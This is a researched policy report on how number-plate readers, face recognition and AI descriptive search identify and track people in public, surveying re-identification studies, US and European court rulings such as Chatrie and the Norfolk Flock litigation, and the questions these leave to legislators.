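# Privacy in public spaces by statute: options for limiting identification and tracking by cameras and AI search

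## How cameras and AI search identify and track people in public

Privacy in public is the interest people have in moving through streets, shops and stations without others being able to name them or reconstruct where they have been. Human limits used to protect that interest with little help from the law. A passer-by who saw a face or a car seldom knew whose it was and soon forgot it, and a police force that wanted to follow someone had to pay officers to do it. Networked cameras and recognition software have weakened this protection by recording everyone who passes and letting people who were never there search the recordings weeks later. Several American states, the European Union and other jurisdictions have passed statutes in response, which differ widely in what they restrict.

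A privacy statute can regulate capture, identification or aggregation. Capture means making an image or other record at a known place and time. Identification links the person or vehicle in that record to a name or another unique identifier, such as a number plate. Aggregation combines separate sightings of one person or vehicle into a location history.

An ordinary shop camera only captures images. An officer who recognises a neighbour in the shop's footage has identified her, but learns only that she bought milk on Tuesday. Software can aggregate footage of a person without knowing their name, and a ban on face recognition would not stop it from following an unknown man in a red coat from camera to camera across a city centre. Police may learn who he is only when he unlocks a front door.

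### Plate readers

An automated license plate reader (plate reader for short) is a camera with software that turns images of license plates into searchable records of plate, place and time. Police in the United States have had plate readers since 1998, according to *EFF's State Legislative Agenda to End ALPR Mass Surveillance* (Schwartz and Alajaji, 2026), from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that campaigns against these systems. According to the agenda, the major change came later, with AI and national data sharing, which joined local cameras into one network. The main American vendors are Flock Safety, Motorola Solutions and Axon.

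The *Brief of Amicus Curiae Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026), from a Washington privacy group, describes what happens when a car passes a camera in Norfolk, Virginia, where two plaintiffs have challenged the city's system in court. The camera photographs the vehicle. Software finds the plate in the image and converts its characters into text, a step that can fail when the plate is dirty or a zero looks like the letter O. The system then compares the text with one or more "hot lists" of wanted plates, which cover stolen cars, vehicles linked to people the police are looking for, and sometimes vehicles that an agency considers suspicious for other reasons. A match is called a hit, and officers typically get an alert in real time.

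Most readings are non-hits, and the system stores those too. According to EFF and ACLU's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation, American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), filed in the same case, each record holds a photograph, the plate number, the vehicle's make, model, colour and distinctive features, and the exact place, date and time, whether or not anyone suspects the driver. The hot-list check does not require keeping non-hits, since a system could discard each one a second after the comparison and still flag the same listed cars. Police keep them so they can search past readings after learning of a crime.

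Police can start the backward search from a plate or from a place and time. A plate search returns that vehicle's sightings from the agency's own cameras and from those of any other agency that shares with it. A search by place and time, called an area search, returns every vehicle recorded there. Vendors have added other tools. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) has quoted Flock's marketing for a "Convoy Search" that finds vehicles often seen together and for a search that finds vehicles seen at several chosen locations. EPIC also describes a function that estimates where a vehicle is likely to go next. A plate identifies a vehicle and not its driver, but police can look up the registered keeper, and most cars have few regular drivers.

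How much of a person's life the records cover depends on how many cameras feed them. EPIC cites a Congressional Research Service finding that by 2020 every US police department serving more than a million residents used plate readers. It also cites a 2025 survey by the Virginia State Crime Commission: of the 251 agencies that replied, 63% had plate readers, and 86% of those bought them from Flock. In the United States, then, it is often a private company's platform that connects one town's cameras to the next. Britain built the connection into the state. The government's data protection assessment, *National ANPR Service*, describes a core national system that receives readings from police forces and other law enforcement agencies. (ANPR, automatic number plate recognition, is the British term.)

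Britain's number-plate camera network has more than 12,000 fixed and nearly 1,900 mobile cameras, according to Liberty Investigates' *Police given AI tech to track ‘suspicious’ car journeys*. Police had used it to raise alerts and to check whether a car with a known plate had been near a crime. A newer app aggregates data from the same cameras and uses machine learning to flag journeys that resemble those of "county lines" gangs, which move drugs along the road network. It can therefore flag drivers whom nobody had yet named as suspects.

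### Face recognition

Face recognition software first detects a face in an image and usually rotates and scales it to a standard position. A neural network then converts the picture into a list of numbers, often several hundred, called a template or embedding. The individual numbers don't correspond to facial measurements such as the distance between the eyes. Developers train the network on many photographs so that two pictures of the same person produce lists that are much closer together than those from pictures of different people.

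The system compares two faces by measuring how close their templates are. A common measure treats each template as an arrow in a space of many dimensions and takes the cosine of the angle between the arrows:

s(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

A score s near 1 means that the templates are almost the same. The system reports a match when s ≥ t, where t is a threshold that someone must choose. Raising t reduces false matches but causes the system to miss more of the people the police are looking for. The threshold therefore affects how many innocent people the police stop, and a legislature can regulate it or leave it to the operator.

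The number of false alerts depends as much on the size of the comparison set as on the threshold. Suppose that, at a given threshold, the software wrongly matches two different people once in ten million comparisons, and a camera checks each passer-by against 10,000 faces. The chance of a false alert is then about one in a thousand per passer-by, so a crowd of 100,000 would produce about 100 false alerts. These figures are illustrative, and measured error rates vary with the software, the image quality and the group of people in front of the camera.

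Police use face recognition in two ways. Live face recognition compares the faces of people walking past a camera with a watchlist, a set of face images that police draw up in advance. The system has to scan everyone who passes to find anyone on the list. According to Guardian figures repeated in Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly*, police in Essex scanned 2.2 million faces in 2024 and 2025 and made 117 arrests. In retrospective face recognition, an investigator compares a face from stored footage with a database. The software typically returns a ranked list of candidates, and a person has to choose among them.

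A live system that immediately deletes the faces it doesn't match can identify some people without building a location history for them. If the operator instead keeps face templates from many cameras, a face works like a number plate that its owner cannot remove, and the system can link every place where those cameras captured it.

### Search by description

Attribute search finds people or vehicles in footage by what they look like, without matching a face or reading a plate. Older systems detect each person and vehicle in the video and attach labels from a fixed list, such as "male", "red jacket", "backpack" or "white van". They store the labels with the camera and the time, and the operator searches by filtering them.

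Newer systems accept free-text searches. One common method uses a model trained on captioned pictures to convert both text and images into lists of numbers that can be compared. The system then ranks stored images by how closely their numbers match those of the typed sentence. Face recognition works similarly, but it starts with a picture of a face instead of words. With free text, officers are no longer limited to the search options on a menu.

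A current example of search by listed attributes is BriefCam, a program that Police Scotland and Aberdeen's city council jointly bought in 2020, according to Police Scotland's *Enhanced CCTV survey*, which consulted the public on the plan to use it. The BBC's *CCTV upgrade could speed up crime suspect tracing* reported at the consultation stage that the program would run on existing cameras in the city centre and three other districts. According to Police Scotland's *Freedom of Information Response* (2025), an operator enters dates, times, clothing, objects or vehicles, and the software presents possible matches for the operator to review. The December 2025 response said a first pilot would start "in the coming months", and the BBC reported on the trial in November 2026.

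BriefCam can also match faces, and Police Scotland committed to disabling that function "at an engineering level". This is a stronger safeguard than telling staff not to use it, but it only prevents face matching within BriefCam. The force also has retrospective face recognition through two systems owned by the Home Office. An operator who used BriefCam to find a man by his hat and bag could technically take a clear frame of his face and search for it in one of those systems. The rules for that system determine whether the operator is allowed to do so.

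American police can search camera images by typing a description. Flock announced a natural-language search of records and images in August 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Controversial Surveillance Startup Flock Adds AI to Police Tech* (2025). Search records reviewed for 404 Media's *How Cops Use Flock to Track People, Not Cars* show at least hundreds of searches for people, including "person on skateboard" and "heavy-set male with a black and white hat". Some searches specified the target's race or signs of political affiliation. Police can therefore use images from a camera sold as a plate reader to look for people as well as vehicles.

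Even a description that fits many people can help identify someone, because adding a place and time quickly narrows the matches. Thousands of men in a city own an orange work vest, but perhaps two of them passed a given corner between 3:00 and 3:30, and one of those two may have got into a car with a legible plate.

Flock is testing a tool, OS Investigate, that can search without a plate, name or physical description. WIRED reporters reconstructed it from files exposed by Flock's login pages, according to The Next Web's *Flock built an AI tool that lets police search for people* (2026). Of the ready-made prompts they examined, 19 concern patterns of movement, and 14 of those require none of these details. An officer instead supplies a place, a period and a behaviour. One prompt finds the vehicles seen most often in a neighbourhood over the past fourteen days, to suggest witnesses. Another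 flags vehicles that visited three or more shops in three days. The tool can then attach names, addresses, relatives and phone numbers to a plate.

The reporters could not see the model's instructions or the checks on Flock's servers, so the finished product may be more restrained than its prompts suggest. Flock did not dispute the features, but told WIRED that the tool is in development with a small group of police partners and may change before any wider release. The order of work is new. The tool first aggregates data about everyone and then identifies whoever fits a pattern, and many people would fit a pattern such as visiting three shops in three days.

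### Why a few sightings single a person out

A few sightings may be enough to single out one person. Thousands of people pass a large railway station at half past eight on a Monday, but far fewer of them are also near a particular school that afternoon, and perhaps only one of those eats in a certain restaurant on Thursday. If one person in a hundred matched each sighting, and the sightings were independent, three sightings would narrow a population of a million to about one person (1,000,000 × 0.01³ = 1). This calculation overstates how quickly sightings narrow the population, because real movements are not independent. For example, people who live in the same suburb often work in the same district.

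The best-known study of how many location points it takes to single out a person is *Unique in the Crowd* (2013), by Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye, César Hidalgo, Michel Verleysen and Vincent Blondel. They used fifteen months of mobile phone records for 1.5 million people in a European country. Each record contained the hour of a call or message and the antenna that handled it. The researchers picked a few points at random from one person's records and checked whether anyone else's records contained all of them. Four points, each a time and a place, were enough to single out 95% of the people. The researchers called the share of people singled out by a given number of random points "unicity".

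Critics objected that using a sample overstates how many people can be singled out, because a person who is unique among a million may match several others among twenty million. Khaled El Emam and colleagues, working from a related study, estimated that the share of people uniquely identified by four data points would fall to about 1% in a dataset of about 20 million people.

Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye (2021) tested the objection in *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets*. Using three months of phone records for a million people, they measured unicity, the share of people singled out by a given number of location points, in samples of growing size. Three points singled out 98% of people in a sample of 100,000 and 93% of the full million, while four points still singled out 98% of the million. They also applied El Emam's method to a sample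 of 200,000 from their data. It predicted that two points would single out 30% of the million, but the true figure was about 70%. Their own model estimated that four points would single out 93% of a population of 60 million.

That last number is an extrapolation. The researchers could prove only a much weaker lower bound for 60 million people, 22% with four points and 87% with five, and the proof assumes that individuals move independently of one another. De Montjoye worked on both studies, so the second is not an outside replication. But the direct measurements up to a million people do not depend on the model, and they are evidence against the claim that uniqueness falls quickly as a dataset grows.

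Linking a unique location trace to a name requires outside information, but ordinary information is often enough. *Mobile Network Data for Public Health*, a 2015 review, cites a study in which the two most-visited phone towers could identify up to 35% of users where home and work addresses were available. *Revealing urban area from mobile positioning data* recounts how people followed celebrities' taxi trips in New York by matching press photographs of them in taxis with a supposedly anonymous file of journeys.

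A phone leaves traces wherever its owner carries it, but a plate reader records cars only on roads where an agency has installed one, so a town with five cameras will collect few records of each car. Plate readers are more precise, though, because they record the spot and the second at which a car passed, while the phone data placed people within roughly a square kilometre and an hour. In 2019, Gao, Sun and Cai applied the same kind of test to plate-reader data from a Chinese city and found that five records singled out about 90% of vehicles' traces.

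A statute that lets agencies keep or sell plate data once they have replaced the plates with codes gives little protection, because the movements alone can identify the driver. Area searches can also single out individuals. If police request every vehicle that was near all three burglaries in a series, they may get back a single plate, which may belong to the burglar or to a courier whose route includes all three streets.

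### Is there privacy in a public place?

The standard objection to laws limiting identification and tracking by cameras and AI search is that what everyone can see is not private. The state requires drivers to display number plates so that others can read them. Passersby have no duty to look away, and a detective could always stand on a corner and take notes. If each of these observations is acceptable, the argument goes, then so is a machine that makes the same ones, and banning it would leave crimes unsolved without any benefit.

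The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argued in a 1998 paper, *Protecting Privacy in an Information Age*, that privacy norms can apply in public. Theories of privacy, she observed, had concentrated on intimate and sensitive information, and had assumed either that no norms applied in public or that applying them would be too burdensome. She gave two reasons for rejecting these assumptions. First, people disclose information in a setting that has its own expectations, and moving it to another setting can break those expectations even when the information was never secret. For example, people in a pharmacy queue expect other customers to see them, but they don't expect an employer to receive a list of everyone there. Second, combining sightings of a person can reveal an illness, an affair or a religion that no single sighting reveals.

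The US Supreme Court had reasoned similarly nine years earlier, in *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press* (1989). Journalists had requested the FBI's criminal-history sheet on a man whose family company had won defence contracts. The sheet listed arrests and court cases, many of them matters of public record somewhere in the country, but the Court allowed the government to withhold it. The Court held that scattered records have a "practical obscurity" because finding them takes a diligent search of many separate offices, and that a single computerised summary removes this obscurity.

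Applied to streets, the idea is that the effort of following someone used to work as a safeguard, and that a database removes it without any legislature having voted to do so. This answers the comparison to a detective with a notebook well, because the detective could watch one corner but could not cover every corner for the past month. The precedent is weaker than the idea because the Court was interpreting an exemption in the Freedom of Information Act, and its ruling protected the man from publication by the government while the FBI kept its compilation.

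The objection still has some force in a narrower form. Practical obscurity does not set the number of sightings at which the intrusion begins, whether five or five hundred. It also gives little reason to forbid a hot-list check that deletes every non-match. It supports limits on stored, searchable histories far more than limits on cameras.

The outcome of this dispute helps decide when American police need a warrant, which is a judge's permission to search a particular place for particular things. To get one, police must show probable cause: facts, given under oath, that make it reasonably likely that the search will turn up evidence of a crime. They need more than a hunch but don't have to be certain. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people against unreasonable "searches". Courts have traditionally not counted watching what anyone can see on the street as a search, so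 officers could do it without a warrant or any particular suspicion. In the Norfolk case, the trial court ruled for the city because, in its view, the cameras do not capture the whole of people's movements, according to Policing Project's *Amicus Brief in Schmidt v. City of Norfolk*. The plaintiffs have appealed.

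## What courts already protect, and what is left to legislators

The Norfolk court asked whether the cameras capture the whole of people's movements, a test that comes from Supreme Court cases about tracking devices and mobile phones. Those cases set a minimum of privacy protection that no American statute can go below, but trial judges disagree about whether it covers roadside cameras.

### From one tracked car to everyone's phone

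The older rule for public roads comes from *United States v. Knotts* (1983). Police had used a radio beeper to help follow a car from Minnesota to Wisconsin. The Court held that this was not a search, because a driver on a public road has no reasonable expectation of privacy in movements that anyone could watch. The justices added that other principles might apply if technology let the police keep any citizen under constant watch.

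In *United States v. Jones* (2012), police hid a GPS tracker on a suspected drug dealer's car and followed it for 28 days. All nine justices agreed this was a search. Five relied on the officers' physical trespass on the car, but an overlapping group of five thought long-term tracking invaded privacy even without a trespass. Justice Samuel Alito reasoned that following a suspect for weeks used to cost so much that police rarely did it, so people could reasonably expect that nobody was recording every trip they made.

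Lawyers call this reasoning the mosaic theory. Each sighting of a car is harmless alone, but many together show habits and relationships, so collecting them can be a search even if no single sighting is. The federal appeals court in Washington had adopted the theory in the same case two years earlier.

The theory's weakness is that it sets no numerical threshold. Alito wrote that four weeks of tracking was surely too long but declined to say when the line had been crossed. Officers have to know before looking whether a judge must approve, and it is little help to know only that the limit is below four weeks. It is also unclear whether sightings are the right thing to count, since two hundred photographs of a car on its way to work may reveal less than two photographs of it outside a cancer clinic.

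*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) applied the idea to phones. Investigators of a string of robberies had obtained phone company records of the cell towers that Timothy Carpenter's phone had used, an average of 101 location points a day. The Court held, by five votes to four, that obtaining seven days or more of such records was a search, and it left shorter periods undecided. The majority reasoned that people carry their phones into homes and doctors' offices, and that because the companies record everyone, police can reconstruct the past of a person whom nobody suspected at the time. The majority called its ruling narrow and wrote that it did not question conventional tools such as security cameras. Vendors rely heavily on that reservation. For example, Flock Safety's *Automated License Plate Readers and the Fourth Amendment* contrasts photographs of passing cars with the "all-encompassing"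 log in *Carpenter*.

Three years later a federal appeals court applied *Carpenter* to aerial cameras. Baltimore's police had hired a company to fly planes over the city and photograph most of it during daylight. People appeared only as dots, but analysts could follow a dot from a crime scene to a house, or match it with footage from cameras on the ground. In *Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle v. Baltimore Police Department* (2021), the Fourth Circuit, which covers Maryland, Virginia, West Virginia and the Carolinas, held by a narrow majority that using these records was a search.

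The planes did not fly at night, so the tracks had gaps, but the judges did not think the gaps made the programme lawful. They distinguished brief tracking, which police could always do, from "prolonged tracking that can reveal intimate details through habits and patterns". That passage is central to *Opening Brief of Appellants* (Soyfer and Frommer, 2026), the plaintiffs' brief in the Norfolk appeal, because the Fourth Circuit will also decide that case.

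### Why two hours of phone data was enough in Chatrie

The latest and broadest ruling is *Chatrie v. United States*, which the US Supreme Court decided six to three on June 29, 2026. In May 2019 a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, of $195,000. Police had camera footage of him apparently talking on a phone, but they did not know his name. They obtained a "geofence" warrant ordering Google to report which phones had been within 150 metres of the credit union during an hour around the robbery.

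The data came from a Google service called Location History, which logged a phone's position about every two minutes, to within roughly 20 metres. Google first gave police records for 19 users, without names. Police picked nine and received two hours of their movements, inside and outside the circle. They then asked for three names, and one was Okello Chatrie's.

The government argued that a two-hour record was too short to reveal much about anyone's life, so obtaining it could not be a search. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the majority, replied that even a short record can show a visit to a psychiatrist or a defence lawyer, and that police who search by place can pick a sensitive location, such as a political rally, and see who was there. She also rejected the idea that constitutional protection begins only once an intrusion has gone far enough. Police who point a heat sensor at a house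 have searched it even if they learn nothing intimate, and the Court's leading wiretap case involved only 18 minutes of recordings.

Kagan also used the difficulty of applying a time limit against the government. If obtaining six hours of data were not a search, could an officer obtain the data from 6 a.m. to noon and then request more starting at 12:30? Could a state and a federal investigation of the same robbery each obtain six hours? The Court now treats obtaining any amount of phone location records as a search.

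The majority in *Chatrie* also relied on the databases' reach into the past. In *Carpenter* the Court had observed that, whoever the suspect turns out to be, the phone company has in effect been following him all along. *Chatrie* extended this reasoning from people to places. Wherever a crime or a protest happens, the database already holds location records for the spot. Taking only two hours of data does not make the surveillance modest, because police choose those hours with hindsight from a record of everything.

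Google's possession of the records did not change the result. Under the third-party doctrine, which comes from 1970s cases about bank records and dialled phone numbers, people lose their expectation of privacy in information they voluntarily give to a business. But the majority held that phone users do not share their location in any ordinary sense. Google had repeatedly prompted them to switch the service on and warned Android users that their devices would not "work correctly" without it. Many people also used the record as a private journal, to remember a restaurant or a walk.

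Alito, in dissent, thought that two hours of movements around a credit union were nothing like the record in *Carpenter*, and that Chatrie had chosen to use an optional service. He also asked how the majority could protect phone locations but not card payments, which reveal visits to clinics and donations to churches. His objection is fair because the majority distinguished bank records without saying how detailed they would have to become before the same reasoning applied.

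In *Chatrie*, the Court decided only that police had made a search, and it sent the question of whether the warrant was valid back to the Fourth Circuit. According to NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026), it is still unclear whether police can write a valid geofence warrant. Smalley's *Oklahoma judge’s Flock ruling shows the power of Supreme Court’s digital evidence* (2026) reports that in August 2026 a federal judge in Mississippi cited *Chatrie* in ruling that "tower dumps", which collect every phone that used a given cell tower, are unconstitutional general warrants. An area search of plate readings has the same structure, because it collects every plate recorded in a given area.

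### Do the phone cases reach cameras?

Much of the reasoning in *Chatrie* applies well to plate readers. According to Soyfer and Frommer, Norfolk has 175 active cameras and pays $2,500 a year for each, or less than $440,000 a year in total. The system logged more than 41 million vehicle readings in about four weeks of spring 2025. Police can look up any car's past sightings even if they did not suspect the driver at the time, which is the feature that troubled the Court in both phone cases. Drivers also have less choice than Google users, because the law requires a number plate.

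The case against rests on three differences between plate readers and phone location records. The most obvious is that plate readers record a person's location far less often. Location History recorded a phone's location about 720 times a day, while Norfolk's cameras photographed the two plaintiffs' cars two to four times a day on average. An officer using plate readings therefore has to guess where a car went between photographs, whereas a phone's record is nearly continuous.

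The public setting matters more in law. Kagan gave two reasons why *Knotts* did not help the government. The beeper in that case was primitive, and it had followed a car only on public roads, which she called crucial to the decision. Location History, by contrast, also tracked people indoors. In a footnote she rejected the argument that a geofence around a bank turned the service into "a public-movements-only technology". She did not say what would follow if a technology did record only public movements, as a roadside plate reader nearly does.

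One answer is that a camera by the entrance to a clinic's car park records a visit about as well as a phone in the waiting room does, even if the car is on a public road when it passes. The objection to *Knotts* in *Jones* also concerned a car on public roads, and five justices still thought 28 days of tracking was too much. *Chatrie* does not settle whether this answer is right.

Drivers also lack the claim to ownership that helped Chatrie. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the result in *Chatrie*, would have reached it by treating the location data as Chatrie's own property, because his contract with Google let him edit, export and erase it. Drivers cannot open, correct or delete Norfolk's records, and nobody uses them as a diary, so his reasoning would hardly help them. But the police would have just as much trouble relying on the third-party doctrine, because Flock's cameras photograph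 the car without the driver handing anything to the company.

If judges apply *Chatrie* fully to plate readers, even looking up where one stolen car was seen in one afternoon is a search, because the amount of data no longer matters. If they hold that the ruling does not extend to public streets, they must return to the mosaic theory and decide how many sightings amount to a search. Both results are awkward, so it is not surprising that trial judges have disagreed.

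### The split among trial judges

In Norfolk, Judge Mark Davis ruled for the city on January 27, 2026, five months before *Chatrie*. WHRO's *A federal judge ruled Norfolk’s Flock surveillance cameras don’t invade people’s privacy* (2026) reports that the city had 176 cameras and that police could search the photographs for 21 days. Over four and a half months, the cameras photographed Lee Schmidt's car 475 times and Crystal Arrington's 325 times. Davis found that the sightings were typically a few miles and 40 to 50 minutes apart, too far apart for police to reconstruct the plaintiffs' routines. He accepted that a larger network might one day violate the Constitution, but ruled that Norfolk's did not yet do so.

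The plaintiffs appealed in February. Soyfer and Frommer, of the Institute for Justice, a libertarian law firm, argue that Davis asked the wrong question by requiring surveillance to catalogue "the whole, or nearly the whole" of a person's movements, which the Baltimore planes had not done either. They also dispute how large the gaps are in practice. The record includes 14 sightings of one car in a single day, from which an officer could work out a route, and testimony that an officer used Flock data to disprove a suspect's account of his route. Norfolk's police chief told the city council that it would be difficult to drive any distance without passing a camera.

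The brief is one side's account, but those facts come from the court record. They show that police can sometimes infer what is missing from the photographs, but not that Norfolk's network comes close to Baltimore's, where analysts could follow a dot from one second to the next. The appeal was still pending on October 7, according to Smalley.

*United States v. Kyle*, an Oklahoma case, had the opposite outcome. In May 2026 a Tulsa County deputy, Freddie Alaniz, noticed a car with California plates and looked it up in Flock's national database. According to *Reason*, he entered "traffic violation" and "investigation" as the grounds for the search, although he had not yet witnessed a violation. The search returned more than 50 sightings in several states over about a month. Alaniz stopped the car and questioned the driver, Melisa Kyle, about her travels. He then searched the car and found a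 large quantity of methamphetamine.

On October 1 Judge Sara Hill threw out the evidence. She acknowledged that plate readers record less than phones do, but wrote that the Supreme Court had protected phone records even though phones also move in public places where people can see their owners. She was troubled by a system that catalogues everyone's whereabouts "over an extended period of time" and lets police use the result for any purpose. MacLean and Zwillinger (2026), in *Oklahoma Federal Court Finds Warrantless ALPR Search Violated the Fourth Amendment*, call the ruling a departure from the previous consensus.

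Hill's reasoning combines two lines of case law that are not quite consistent. She took from *Chatrie* the concern about databases that let police look back in time. She kept from *Jones* the requirement that tracking last a while, although *Chatrie* had rejected a minimum period for phones. Under her ruling, police in Oklahoma still cannot tell whether a three-day lookup needs a warrant.

The next day a California judge dismissed a suit that challenged San Jose's plate readers under the state constitution. In late November a federal judge in Alabama, Bill Lewis, refused to exclude plate-reader evidence against a man accused of taking a minor across state lines for sex. Lewis relied on the *Knotts* rule about public roads, according to *Flock cameras score fourth Amendment win as courts split* (Sanders, 2026). Hill had worried that plate readers might come to resemble a fleet of drones over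 a city. Lewis replied that he had to judge the system as it was, without guessing how Flock might develop it.

The cases in which judges found a search are not the ones with the most sightings, though they should be if the mosaic theory explained the rulings.

| Case | Location points per day | Period covered | Did the court find a search? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Carpenter* (phone) | about 101 | 7 days or more | Yes |
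| *Chatrie* (phone) | about 720 | 2 hours | Yes |
| Norfolk, Schmidt's car | about 3.5 | 4.5 months | No |
| Norfolk, Arrington's car | about 2.4 | 4.5 months | No |
| *Kyle* (car) | about 1.7 | about a month | Yes |
| *Martin* (car) | 0.1 | 30 days | No |

The last row is *United States v. Martin*, a Virginia case in which a judge held that three photographs in 30 days were not a search. Techdirt's *Federal Court Says Three Hits From Flock ALPR Cameras Isn’t Enough* (2024) discusses the case. Cameras photographed Schmidt's car about twice as often per day as Kyle's, yet only Kyle won. The sightings of Kyle's car stretched across several states, and the deputy had actually run the search, whereas Schmidt and Arrington challenged the whole system. But the main difference is that Judge Davis considered how complete a picture the photographs gave, while Judge Hill considered what kind of tool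 the police were using.

Even the number of photographs to count can be ambiguous. In *Martin*, the defendant's car appeared in three photographs, but one Flock query returned the maximum of 2,500 results, most of which must have shown other people's cars. A judge could count only the three photographs that told the police something about the defendant, or all the results they looked at.

The detail about the query comes from *United States v. Sturdivant*, a 2025 robbery case in the United States District Court for the Northern District of Ohio, in which the judge collected the figures from earlier decisions. The case-law post *N.D.Ohio* reproduces part of the list, which ranges from two images in one case to 106 results at 33 locations in another. The judge thought the evidence in *Sturdivant* was a "qualitative leap forward" from most of those cases and warned that police put such evidence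 at risk by not getting a warrant. He called the constitutional question "close and difficult" but refused to exclude the evidence.

Commentators disagree about where the case law is heading. Jacob Sullum, writing in Reason eight days after *Kyle*, welcomed the ruling but thought challenges were still unlikely to succeed, since courts had almost uniformly rejected them and the San Jose dismissal was far more typical than *Kyle*. The law professor Matthew Tokson argues in *Courts Are Striking Down Warrantless Flock Camera Use* (2026) that recent federal and state cases indicate that the cameras are unconstitutional.

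Sullum describes the record so far more accurately, and the Alabama decision, which came after both articles, supports him. But many of the rulings that favor his view are older than *Chatrie*, and the judges who wrote them could assume that police may freely collect a small amount of location data. That assumption no longer holds for phones. Trial judges do not bind one another, so the Norfolk appeal matters more than any of these decisions. The Fourth Circuit will have to reconcile its own Baltimore ruling with *Knotts*, and its decision will bind federal trial courts in five states.

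### Courts that do not count sightings

American judges have to decide whether police conducted a search before they can consider whether it was justified. If there was no search, the Fourth Amendment requires no justification. European courts find an interference with privacy much more easily and focus mostly on whether the state had a good enough reason and clear enough rules.

The German Federal Constitutional Court went furthest in a decision of December 18, 2018, on plate checks in Bavaria. Police cameras there read every passing plate, compared it with lists of wanted vehicles and deleted it at once if there was no match. In 2008 the same court had held that such a check did not interfere with a driver's rights if the system erased unmatched plates immediately and without trace. In 2018 it reversed that position, reasoning that the police read every plate deliberately to find out whether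 the car is wanted, so a driver whose plate produces no match has still been checked. The judges thought that people should be able to travel without the state recording them and without having to show that they have done nothing wrong.

The state could still check plates, but it had to justify doing so, and the court struck down parts of the Bavarian law because they allowed checks for purposes that were not important enough. A legislature that follows this approach need not decide how many sightings add up to an intrusion on privacy, since even one reading requires a reason. The drawback is that a harmless check, which finds a stolen car and stores no data, needs the same kind of legal basis as a much more intrusive one.

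In *R (Bridges) v. Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020), the English Court of Appeal held that live face recognition in Cardiff interfered with Edward Bridges's privacy, even though the system almost immediately deleted the face data of people who were not on the watchlist. The court ruled against the police because the rules left officers too free to decide whom to put on the watchlist and where to place the cameras.

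The European Court of Human Rights, whose rulings bind the members of the Council of Europe, considered face recognition in *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023). In August 2019, Nikolay Glukhin rode the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of an activist who was facing prison for peaceful protests. Police found pictures of him on the messaging service Telegram, identified him and arrested him in the metro a few days later. A Russian court fined him 20,000 roubles for failing to give notice of a one-man demonstration.

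Russia did not admit using face recognition, and its law did not require police to record its use. The European Court of Human Rights inferred its use from how quickly police had found Glukhin and from the lack of another explanation. The court held unanimously that Russia had violated his rights to privacy and free expression. It found that using such an intrusive method against a peaceful protester for a minor offence met no pressing social need, and that using live face recognition to find and arrest him made the intrusion more serious.

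The ruling does not ban all police use of face recognition, and a case about a wanted murderer could well end differently. Russia had also left the Convention system by then, so its government could easily ignore the judgment. But the court weighed the seriousness of the offence, which American courts do not do when deciding whether a search has taken place.

### What the rulings leave to legislators

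Courts answer the questions that parties bring to them. In the United States, that question has almost always been whether police needed a warrant to look at certain records, but a camera statute has to answer several others. Alito argued in his *Chatrie* dissent that legislatures are primarily responsible for regulating new investigative methods, and that courts have been reluctant to add constitutional rules where a legislature has built a reasonable scheme. One of his examples is a 2013 decision that upheld collecting DNA from arrested people, partly because a state statute limited how officials could use it. If he is right, a careful statute protects drivers and makes a camera system more likely to survive a challenge.

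None of the American rulings sets a deadline for deleting records. Police in Norfolk could look back 21 days because Virginia's legislature chose that period, and Alaniz could look back a month because Flock's database held a month of records. Even a strict warrant rule would control only access, so an agency could store every driver's movements for ten years as long as a judge approved each look at the records. The Constitution settles only in outline how a statute should word such a rule.

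The rulings give little guidance on permissible purposes. The Fourth Amendment lets police look up a car out of curiosity if doing so is not a search, and even a warrant requires evidence only of a crime, not of a serious one. Norfolk's police used their cameras for months without any policy, according to Soyfer and Frommer, and then adopted an order that allowed use "for law enforcement purposes only". A legislature can require the kind of weighing the judges did in *Glukhin* and reserve some searches for serious offences.

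The judges in Norfolk and Oklahoma also did not have to decide whether, or on what conditions, a police force may share its plate readings with another force. Norfolk's police department had access to 43 more cameras in the city owned by others, including the housing authority, a university, and Home Depot and Lowe's stores, and it shared its own data with hundreds of agencies. WHRO reports that outside agencies accessed one small Virginia town's data nearly seven million times in a year, before a July 2025 state law restricted access.

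The Constitution mostly does not restrict private collection. The Fourth Amendment restrains the government and anyone acting on its behalf, so a shopping centre may photograph every plate in its car park and build location histories for its own use. Techdirt points out that after *Carpenter* some agencies began to buy location data from brokers instead of seeking warrants. Without a statute, a company's own policy may be the only safeguard. In *Chatrie*, as Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson noted, officers first asked Google for further data and account details on all 19 devices, and settled for fewer only because Google insisted. Google has since moved Location History onto users' own devices, which it says leaves it unable to answer such warrants, but this was a business decision that other companies need not follow.

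Remedies are limited even when a search violates someone's rights. The usual remedy is to exclude the evidence, but judges make an exception when officers relied in good faith on a warrant that later proves defective. NC Criminal Law predicts that this exception will defeat Chatrie despite his victory in the Supreme Court. Exclusion helps only people whom the state prosecutes. If Alaniz had found nothing in Kyle's car, there would have been no evidence to exclude. Kyle could have sued him, but American officers do not pay damages unless earlier cases had clearly established that their conduct was unlawful. Trial judges are split over plate readers, so a court would probably have found that the law was not clearly established. Schmidt and Arrington, whom nobody accused of anything, sued in October 2024 and were still waiting for the Fourth Circuit to rule two years later.

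## What police gain from these systems, and how to measure it

A legislature that restricts police cameras needs to know how many cases would go unsolved because of the restriction. Few of the proposed laws would take the cameras down. A law might instead shorten the time police can keep records, or require a warrant to search them. The total number of crimes solved with cameras overstates the effect of such a rule, because it includes cases that detectives would have solved anyway and cases in which the rule would still have allowed the search that mattered.

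Hardly anyone has measured what police gain from these systems. Researchers have mostly studied what happens to crime when a city installs a whole system, and police and vendors mostly publish successes.

### Why a list of solved cases is not enough

The *ALPR Annual Report 2025* from the police in Livermore, a Californian city with 78 cameras, is typical. It counts 225 hits on stolen vehicles and 23 on vehicles linked to felonies, and briefly describes cases such as a burglary at a gun shop that ended in two arrests. The successes are probably real, but the report gives no way to tell how many of these suspects the police would have caught without the cameras.

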